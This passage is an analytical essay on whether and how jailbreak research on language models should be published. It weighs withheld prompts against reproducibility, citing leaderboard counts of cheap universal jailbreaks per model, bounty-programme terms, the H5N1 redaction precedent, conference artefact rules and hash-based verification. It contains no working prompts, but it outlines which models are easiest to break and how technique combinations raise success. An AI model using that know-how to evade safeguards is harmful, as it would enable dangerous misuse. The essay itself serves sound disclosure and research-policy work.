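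The developer may also close a second team's account before the team finishes, a risk for anyone who tests safeguards. Six of the nine companies Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage outside testing.

### Separating the two losses

Some reproducibility is lost because the model changes, and critics of restricted release should not blame secrecy for that loss. The table shows what outsiders can still do in each situation.

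| | Prompts, code and outputs published | Prompts, code and outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | They can rerun the experiment on the same model | They can attempt only a replication; all of the loss comes from withholding |
| Hosted model that has since changed | They can recount and rescore the saved answers, but cannot repeat the original test | They can attempt only a replication on a different target; publication would recover part of the loss |

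The two teams could estimate how much each loss contributes to their 25-point gap. Suppose the first team reruns its private prompts on the day of the second team's test, with the same judge, and gets 45 successes instead of 60. About 15 points of the gap probably come from changes to the model since the original test, which publishing the prompts would not have prevented. The other 10 points could reflect the second team's weaker prompts, although with 100 requests each, a difference that size could also be chance.

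But nobody else can run this check while the first team keeps its prompts private. Readers who doubted the original 60% would have to take the team's word for the 45% as well.

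## Whether withholding keeps a method from attackers

Withholding prompts and code makes a result harder to check, and that cost is worth paying only if secrecy keeps the jailbreak from people who would misuse it. Suppose a researcher shows a universal jailbreak to the developer and nobody else. Her silence protects the public if four conditions hold:

- Attackers are unlikely to find the same jailbreak, or an equally good one, by themselves.
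- The jailbreak is not already circulating among them.
- It gives them something useful that they could not easily get elsewhere.
- It stays secret until the developer has fixed the model.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, studied a general version of this problem. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed the argument from computer security that openness helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that this is often true of software because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it spreads easily. They warned AI researchers not to assume the same of AI.

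Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they cannot understand and apply it. Those who gain most are capable enough to use the method but not to discover it, a range the framework calls the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if the publication tells them something new or brings more people to work on the problem, provided that an effective solution exists and can spread easily. The table applies these factors to jailbreaks.

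| Factor | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the method anyway? | Depends on how well the model resists a cheap search | Matters less, because attackers can often remove the safeguards from their own copy |
| Does publication tell defenders anything new? | Little for a developer that has had private notice; more for companies that build on the model | More, because the researcher cannot list everyone who runs the model |
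| Is there an effective fix? | Often a partial one, such as a new classifier | A partial one for hosted copies; none that binds an attacker with a private copy |
| How does the fix spread? | The developer updates the service for everyone | Each host has to act, and private copies may never change |

For a hosted model, private notice provides most of the defensive benefit, so publishing a working prompt mainly adds risk. Publishing adds less risk for an open-weight model. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* points to a growing body of research showing that the safeguards on such models are easy to bypass, so someone with a private copy has little need of the researcher's prompt. This weakens Transluce's argument that a flaw nobody can patch is a reason for secrecy. A prompt that works only on an open-weight model is probably one of the safer ones to publish, once the main hosts have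 had time to add a filter.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. A jailbreak of a hosted model exploits a product that one company controls, so it is closer to a software flaw than the cases they had in mind. They considered only the effects on security, so the scientific value of a reproducible result has to be weighed separately.

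Two of their recommendations apply to jailbreak papers. The first is that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable, because many people would need help that a state's hackers may not. The second is that researchers should not justify publishing a method by saying that someone else will publish it soon or that similar work is already available. Researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This is a good answer to Zou and colleagues and to Chao and colleagues, who both defended publication partly by arguing that attackers already had similar methods. It is less helpful to a researcher deciding what to do today, because withholding her own method will not remove the ones others have released.

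### How cheaply attackers can find their own

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how easily an attacker could replace a withheld jailbreak. In the week of 13 July 2026, the researchers tested four leading models with combinations of mostly public techniques. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

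| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure, from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, as many as about 3 in 1,000 could still work, at the usual 95% confidence level.

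On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was universal. Withholding one prompt does little to protect a model like that, because an attacker with similar tools can soon find another. A prompt that defeats Claude Fable 5 would be much harder to replace, so withholding it could meaningfully protect that model.

An average across the four models would hide this difference, and nobody could calculate one properly because two of the costs are only lower bounds. Even a single model's average can mislead. FAR.AI put the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, but none of the expert's combinations was universal for biological requests to that model. FAR.AI also claims in its announcement that $58 bought an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every area. Both results can be true only if that attack fell short of 75% in biology. Researchers also can't assume that a more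 capable model is harder to jailbreak. Davies found only a weak correlation, with capability scores accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took skilled people time to build, so a beginner would probably spend more. But FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's refusals, and Gleave explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The UK AI Security Institute, which had early access, often needed only hours to find universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A zero in the table therefore means only that a cheap search failed, and a skilled team might still succeed.

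Withholding a jailbreak stops only the attackers who could use it but could not find one themselves. For Grok 4.5 this group is small, because many people who could use a prompt could also find one. For GPT-5.6 Sol it is much larger, and includes everyone who can paste a prompt but cannot match a government testing team. If one jailbreak works on both models, the researcher should base her decision on GPT-5.6 Sol, because withholding the jailbreak stops more attackers there.

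### What a jailbreak adds

A jailbreak that is hard to find may still be of little use. Timm and colleagues checked whether the models' answers were relevant and specific enough to act on, but did not directly test whether they were accurate or would bring an attacker closer to a weapon. The count of 385 universal jailbreaks therefore does not measure harm. Timm and colleagues argue that developers should not be reassured by this, since stronger models lose little of their ability when jailbroken.

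An attacker who meets a refusal can also try a different model. Withholding a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 does little to stop someone who wants a phishing email, because Grok 4.5 can write one and is far easier to jailbreak. It may do a lot to stop someone who wants a sophisticated exploit that only a model at Fable's level can produce. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this in June, and a researcher would find it hard to settle without access to several models and a specialist to judge the answers.

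### Jailbreaks in private hands

Researchers also can't easily tell whether a jailbreak is already circulating. The Indian Express reported that some people hoard jailbreaks for their own use, and these people have good reason to leave no public trace. If someone is already secretly using the jailbreak a researcher has found, withholding it from the public won't affect that person, but reporting it to the developer might, because a fix would stop the hoarder too. The researcher therefore has a strong reason to notify the developer privately, even when withholding the jailbreak from the public achieves nothing.

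Researchers can also sell unpublished jailbreaks legitimately. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, accepts jailbreaks of any company's widely used models and generally pays up to $5,000 each. It contacts the affected developer after reaching an agreement with the researcher, who must keep the details confidential until 0DIN publishes them.

0DIN also sells early access. Figueroa (2025), in *ODIN Product Launch*, announced a subscription feed that would receive new jailbreaks within hours of 0DIN's researchers validating them. Paying subscribers can see sample prompts and responses, while the free plan gives only a summary of each report. On 23 October 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 790 hidden ones, and promised customers "hundreds of days of early access".

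Under the terms of 2 October 2026, 0DIN has no deadline for publishing a flaw in a model. It publishes only after deciding, at its sole discretion, that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. For a flaw in an application built on a model, a developer that responds gets at most 120 days.

This arrangement lets paying companies test and protect their products while a jailbreak still works, which a strict embargo would not. But each subscriber is another possible source of a leak, and companies that cannot afford the feed have to wait. 0DIN also has a financial reason not to hurry, since it sells early access. It could reassure outsiders by publishing the date of each report and the date it judged the flaw fixed.

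Given the 790 hidden reports, a researcher who finds nothing like her jailbreak in public cannot conclude that she is the only person who knows it. The reports do not show that attackers have the reported jailbreaks, or that all of them still work.

### Whether the secret outlasts the fix

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 2,600 software vulnerabilities and found that other people had independently rediscovered 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. For both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

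Those figures suggest that even a short embargo carries some risk, but they don't show that the risk disappears after a month. People stop finding a flaw once the vendor has patched it, which may partly explain why rediscoveries are concentrated early on. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, points out that slower patching gives people more time to rediscover a flaw.

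Language models may be shortening the time that software flaws stay secret. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argued on a security mailing list that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six known bugs. GPT-5.5 found the intended bug in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, checked 14,090 flaws found by its AI system against public records, and only 85 matched. Unit 42 still concluded that many organisations are scanning the same software, because most of the 85 became public two to eight weeks after it found them.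 The comparison would have missed any flaws that other people had found and kept private.

None of these rates applies directly to jailbreaks. An attacker who wants to break into a particular program may need a particular bug, but someone who wants a harmful answer can use almost any universal jailbreak. A low rate of exact rediscovery would therefore offer little reassurance if there were many equivalent jailbreaks. 0DIN evidently expects duplicate reports, because it splits the reward when people report the same serious flaw within seven days, but its terms do not state how often this happens.

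Developers' slow or partial fixes make this condition hard to meet. If a developer needs two weeks to block a jailbreak that took months to find, secrecy has a good chance of lasting long enough. If the developer never responds, withholding can only delay an attacker's discovery of the method. That delay may still be valuable, particularly for biological weapons, but the researcher should not claim that it gives the developer time to finish a fix.

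### The idea, the code and the tested prompts

Researchers can publish some parts of a jailbreak paper and withhold others, and each part saves an attacker a different amount of work. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a scientific insight is most useful to skilled people who had nearly reached it, while code is most useful to less skilled people, because experts can often reconstruct it from the paper.

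An attacker who has only a general description of an attack still has to write a program or prompts, test them and fix what fails. That used to require considerable skill, but Fang and colleagues' AI agents did it for 30 published attacks, taking less than half an hour each on average. Publishing only a general description is therefore becoming a weaker protection, especially if it includes enough detail for a scientist to attempt a replication.

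Released code saves the attacker most of this work and can produce new prompts after a developer has blocked the published ones. A tested set of prompts requires the least skill to use but may go out of date fastest. Timm and colleagues adapted public prompts instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked widely shared wording. Developers don't always block such wording, as the DeepSeek-V4-Pro case showed.

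Testing also reveals which techniques work well together, and FAR.AI's results suggest how much that knowledge helps. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of random combinations of the same techniques. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. A researcher who withholds her prompts but ranks the techniques in them by effectiveness could still save an attacker a lot of trial and error. Barton-Cooper avoided this by numbering the components of his prompt instead of naming them.

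Withholding the exact prompts is most useful while they still work on a well-defended model, and against people who could not write their own. It makes sense to withhold the general idea only if it is new, because a technique that attackers already discuss on public forums will remain available anyway.

### Evidence from real misuse

There is little direct evidence that attackers have used published jailbreak papers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not trace the reported jailbreaking by Boko Haram and Russian cybercriminals to any paper. Timm and colleagues cite a lawsuit and news reports about lone attackers who allegedly used chatbots to plan shootings and bombings. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic caught Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. These cases show that dangerous people use language models, but some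 may not have needed a jailbreak, and others may have written their own or copied one from a forum.

When Culp blamed publication for the computer worms of 2001, he could point to published code in some of them. A jailbreak is harder to trace to a publication because an attacker can reword the prompt in seconds, and only the developer of a hosted model is likely to have a record of it. If the attacker runs an open-weight model privately, there may be no record that anyone else can see.

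FAR.AI's staff drew on research papers, public code and online communities to build their toolkit. This is indirect evidence that published work could help attackers, but it does not show how much any one paper contributed.

Developers could provide better evidence from their own records. For each widely read jailbreak paper, a company could count the accounts that used the method for harmful requests in the months before and after publication. A sharp rise would support withholding, but the company would have to separate attackers from the researchers and curious users a paper also attracts. Steady use beforehand would show that the method was already circulating. Anthropic already investigates some of the people who misuse its models, and it could publish such counts without revealing any prompts.

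## Ways to let others check a result without publishing the attack

A researcher who keeps a working prompt private can still let other people test much of what she claims about it. Take a fictional paper about Rowan, a hosted model. Its author makes four claims:

- Her jailbreak got harmful answers to 72 of 120 requests, a success rate of 60%.
- Those answers were specific enough to help an attacker.
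- The method works with prompts other than her own.
- The developer's fix has stopped it.

The table compares seven ways of supporting claims like these without putting the prompts online straight away.

| Arrangement | What a reader can verify | What remains on trust | Who bears the cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Anything still testable when the date arrives | Everything until then | The author, who waits; users, if the fix is late | The model has changed, or the author keeps postponing |
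| Gated access to prompts | Those admitted can test the prompts; others can read their reports | That the gatekeeper admits critics as well as friends | Whoever vets applicants, possibly for years | Someone leaks the prompts, or nobody answers applications |
| Private artefact review by a conference | That reviewers received the files and accepted the paper | The reviewers' skill and effort | Mostly volunteer reviewers | Reviewers run the scoring code but never test the jailbreak |
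| Replication by a named independent team | That other people got a similar result | The team's competence and independence | The team and its funders | The developer changes the model before the team starts |
| Scoring code and redacted outputs | The scoring rules, and whether the answers shown are empty | That the answers are genuine and typical | The author, who has to redact them | She picks flattering examples or redacts too little |
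| Tests on an open-weight stand-in | That the method works on a model anyone can run | That the hosted model behaves the same way | The author, and readers who need computing power | The published prompts also work on hosted models |
| Published hash of the withheld files | That files shown later are the original ones | Whether the files are complete and the results true | Almost nobody | The author loses a file, or never shows the files to anyone |

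An author will usually need several of these methods. For example, scoring code and redacted answers help readers judge the first two claims about Rowan, but not the fix.

### Independent teams and stand-in models

An outside team can reproduce the result with the author's prompts or replicate it with new ones. Either check is more convincing if the team identifies itself and discloses any ties to the author or the developer.

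The team has to start before the developer fixes Rowan, because afterwards the prompts will probably fail whether or not the original claim was true. The author can reduce this problem without delaying the warning by sending the files to the team and the developer on the same day. The team doesn't need to repeat the whole experiment. If it tries 40 of the 120 requests, chosen at random, and gets 24 successes, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 45% to 74%. A sample of this size is enough to detect an invented result, but not to distinguish a true rate of 60% from one of 50%.

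The team may also find it hard to publish its work. USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, will not accept replication papers for its August 2027 meeting. However, NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, invites papers that reproduce or audit earlier evaluations.

A stand-in model avoids the need for trusted people, because anyone can download it and run the test. But the author cannot publish her Rowan prompts for this test, since attackers would try them on Rowan. She would have to prepare a weaker set and confirm that it fails on the main hosted models. A jailbreak that works on one model may also fail on another, so success on the stand-in is only modest evidence about Rowan.

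### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used standard, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, or to work out an unknown file from its hash alone.

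The author of the Rowan paper could use hashes as follows.

1. When she finishes testing, she saves the prompts, code, settings, answers and scores as separate files, and adds a different long random string to each.
2. She runs every file through SHA-256 and lists the results.
3. She publishes the list somewhere that records the date and does not let her edit it. She keeps the files private.
4. Months later, she gives one or more of the files to an auditor.
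5. The auditor computes the hashes again and compares them with the published list. If they match, nobody has altered those files since the list appeared.

Without the random strings, someone could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and see whether it matched. Keeping the prompts and answers in separate files lets the author show an auditor the answers without revealing the prompts.

A match does not show that the result was true. If the author had invented all 72 successes before she computed the hashes, the files would still match. She could also have run the experiment three times and saved only the best run.

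If the author later says that her original prompts still work or have stopped working, the hash lets an auditor confirm that she did not replace them. This would have helped readers in the earlier example, who had to trust the first team's report of its private rerun.

A hash also makes redacted outputs more useful. Because the hash fixes the answers in advance, the author can let a public lottery draw decide which 12 of the 72 successes to print, so she cannot choose the most impressive. If a quarter of the 72 were empty, a random 12 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. Readers could detect widespread lenient scoring, but they could not judge the accuracy of blacked-out passages.

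### Who gets through the gate

The restricted access that Barton-Cooper and 0DIN already offer is more useful to people who protect models than to people who want to check a claim. An academic who doubts Barton-Cooper's success rates is neither an affected developer nor a government institute, and would have to pay for 0DIN's subscription feed.

For sensitive files, USENIX recommends Zenodo, a research repository that stores material permanently and lets the author control access without building her own system. This solves the problem of lost files, but the author has an interest in turning away critics. She could publish the number of applications and refusals, or leave decisions about access to an institution such as the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

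### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, biologists tried to arrange gated access on a much larger scale. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to model transmission between humans. The natural virus rarely passed between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

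The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. It recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the details that would let others repeat the experiments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The government promised to develop a secure system for giving the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need.

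The recommendation did not bind the journals, *Nature* and *Science*. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that they agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government created the system. No such system existed, although Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that a group of security researchers had seen the need for one about five years earlier.

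The government never got the system working for these papers. A limited network for distributing the methods was hard to set up, and experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 pointed to complications under national laws and international agreements. One agreement linked countries' sharing of flu samples to a share in the benefits of the research, so those countries might have seen restricted results as a breach and stopped sending samples. The experts recommended publishing both papers in full.

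NSABB met again in March. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that, by then, assessments had found redaction too difficult to arrange and officials had effectively removed the option, so members had to choose between full publication and none. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision.

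Practical difficulties were one reason for the change. The majority also concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data would enable misuse directly. Both sides agreed there was still a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive results with selected people. *Nature*'s editors, however, decided that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected recipients.

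Jailbreak researchers face fewer obstacles, because no agreement on virus samples applies to them and the developer of a hosted model can fix it without help from health officials around the world. But scientists who might want to check a jailbreak also work in many countries, and someone still has to decide which of them qualify. The US government tried to design its system when the papers were nearly ready to print. An author who promises gated access before anyone has agreed to run it could end up in the same position.

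### Private review at USENIX Security

Security conferences already have procedures for inspecting files that authors cannot publish. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* that all the top-tier ones have adopted artefact policies and artefact evaluation.

For its 2027 conference, USENIX requires every submission to include an appendix that either describes the artefacts and how to get them or explains why the authors cannot provide them. It expects authors to publish the artefacts once it accepts the paper, but acknowledges that "some artifacts cannot be shared publicly" for reasons such as licensing terms, "adversarial risk" or harm to the people studied. Authors should still submit these artefacts for review if they can, and only the assigned reviewers may see them.

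USENIX's 2026 rules for artefacts apply this exception strictly. They accepted "ethical concerns (in some cases, e.g., interview transcripts or zero-day exploits)" as a possible reason for withholding files. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw for which the vendor has no fix yet.) If the reviewers rejected the reason, the authors had to share the files or lose their place. Authors also had to publish all files that were not sensitive, and USENIX would withdraw its acceptance if they restricted access to them. Under rules like these, the Rowan paper could withhold its prompts but not its scoring code.

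A separate committee could then test the artefacts at the authors' request. At least two members examined each submission in confidence, including exploits under embargo, and had to delete their copies afterwards. Papers could earn badges for working code and reproduced results even if the files never became public. *USENIX Security*, an unofficial page of statistics, lists 394 papers with available artefacts in 2025, of which 150 also had a badge for reproduced results. The other papers did not necessarily fail the test, which is optional.

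A badge would mean less for a jailbreak of a hosted model. In the second round of 2026, authors applied for the test in June and got the decision in late July, months after most would have run their experiments. By then the developer might have fixed the model, in which case the committee could check only the saved answers.

USENIX also requires authors to share artefacts through anonymous links that do not track visitors, to keep authors and reviewers anonymous to each other. If a dangerous prompt leaked from such a link, the author would have no record of who had opened it.

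USENIX has relaxed its ethics rules as well. For 2026, as *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains, it required every submission to include an ethics analysis that considered the interests of everyone affected. For 2027, it only strongly encourages an ethics appendix. Reviewers may ask for more information and can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

### The rules at NeurIPS

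In its code of ethics, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors who expose a security vulnerability to "follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This works badly for jailbreaks because several large developers exclude jailbreaks from these procedures, and a private bounty may forbid publication without the company's consent. NeurIPS also asks for enough information to reproduce the results, but this can include a description of the code instead of the code itself. An author who reports a jailbreak in the main track therefore has some freedom to withhold files.

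She has much less in the track for evaluations and datasets, where NeurIPS requires the code and datasets for accepted papers to be public by the deadline for the final version. According to the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, a paper may be removed from the proceedings if its authors don't publish their dataset.

NeurIPS allows gated datasets in this track as "an exceptional measure" if the restriction is necessary for the public good. The access procedure must already exist, be open to a large section of the public, provide quick responses, and be certain to last for many years. The model for such a procedure is PhysioNet, a medical data service that admits anyone who learns and accepts its rules for handling patient data.

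These conditions are a poor fit for a collection of working jailbreaks. If only developers and government institutes had access, the collection would not be open to a large section of the public, but admitting everybody who completed a course and accepted some rules would also let in any attacker willing to do the same. The conditions suit older jailbreaks, or prompts that elicit only mildly harmful answers.

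Authors in this track may also keep a private test set, for instance to prevent contamination, but the main contribution must be public. Transluce holds back some attack prompts for a similar reason.

### A proposal for confidential panels

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough form of private review. The paper is mainly about developers who claim a model is safe enough to release but do not publish the evidence. Its proposed rules would also cover many jailbreak papers, because they apply to any paper that tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks on its own or help with biological weapons.

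Authors would list their safety claims and choose one of three levels of disclosure for each. By default, they would publish everything needed to repeat the test. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel would examine the files and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on how well they support the claim. If the panel could not see the files either, the claim could appear in the paper as background but could not support a conclusion about whether the model was safe. Pliny's unverified universal jailbreak of July 2026 would belong in the last group.

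The panel would have five to seven members from universities, government institutes and independent evaluators. It would work on a secure system that logged every visit and prohibited local copies, which would avoid the weakness of USENIX's anonymous links. An outside institution, such as a government AI safety institute, would host the files, and only the host would know who the authors were.

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each paper would take 40 to 60 hours of the panel's time, or roughly six to twelve hours per member. That is probably enough to read the prompts, rescore a sample of answers and notice missing controls, but it may not be enough to test a difficult jailbreak thoroughly on a live model. In their invented example, the panel approves a claim but notes that the automated judge disagreed with human scorers on about 8% of a sample, an error the authors had left out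 of their calculation. The panel's statement appears in the published paper, so readers would learn this without seeing the prompts.

The main weakness is that few people are qualified, and many of them have worked with the companies concerned. Vishwarupe and colleagues would shrink the pool further by excluding members who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or taken money from the authors' organisation in the past two. They suggest a trial of at most five papers a year, so most authors would still have to make their own arrangements.

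### A release schedule for the Rowan paper

Testing for the Rowan paper ends on 30 November 2026. Its author plans to submit it to the second round of USENIX Security 2027 and sets a 60-day embargo. The conference dates in the schedule are real.

| Date | What happens | Who can check | What becomes checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | She sends all files to Rowan's developer and a named outside team, and publishes the hashes | The developer and the team | The 60% success rate and the usefulness of the answers |
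| 10 January 2027 | The developer announces a fix; the team retries the prompts and adds variants | The team | Whether the fix has stopped the jailbreak |
| 29 January | She submits all files to the conference in confidence | The conference's reviewers | The arithmetic and the scoring of every answer |
| 30 January | She posts the paper online with the scoring code, dates, the team's report and 12 randomly chosen, redacted answers | Everyone | The scoring rules, and whether many successes were empty |
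| 11 August | The conference publishes the paper, with code and weaker prompts for an open-weight stand-in | Everyone | Whether the method works on another model |
| 11 February 2028 | She releases the prompts if the affected models are fixed; otherwise, only vetted applicants get them | Everyone, or vetted applicants | Whether the prompts match the hashes, and whether the fix still holds |

USENIX allows authors to post a paper online during review, so a researcher can keep to her embargo date even if the paper is still under review. She should leave her published hashes out of the anonymous submission, because a reviewer who searched for them would find her name.

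The outside team's work in December is the most important step, because by August nobody else will be able to repeat the original test. Releasing the prompts in 2028 will not bring back the old version of Rowan. If the developer blocks the jailbreak on 2 December, the team will not be able to repeat the test either, unless the developer gives it access to the earlier version. The author should therefore ask for that access when she sends the report.

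If the developer has not fixed Rowan by 30 January, she can still post the paper without the prompts. She would replace her claim about the fix with the team's finding that the jailbreak still worked on a stated date. If Rowan or another model remained vulnerable in February 2028, she would open the files only to vetted applicants. The paper should name an institution to handle those applications, in case she has changed jobs by then.
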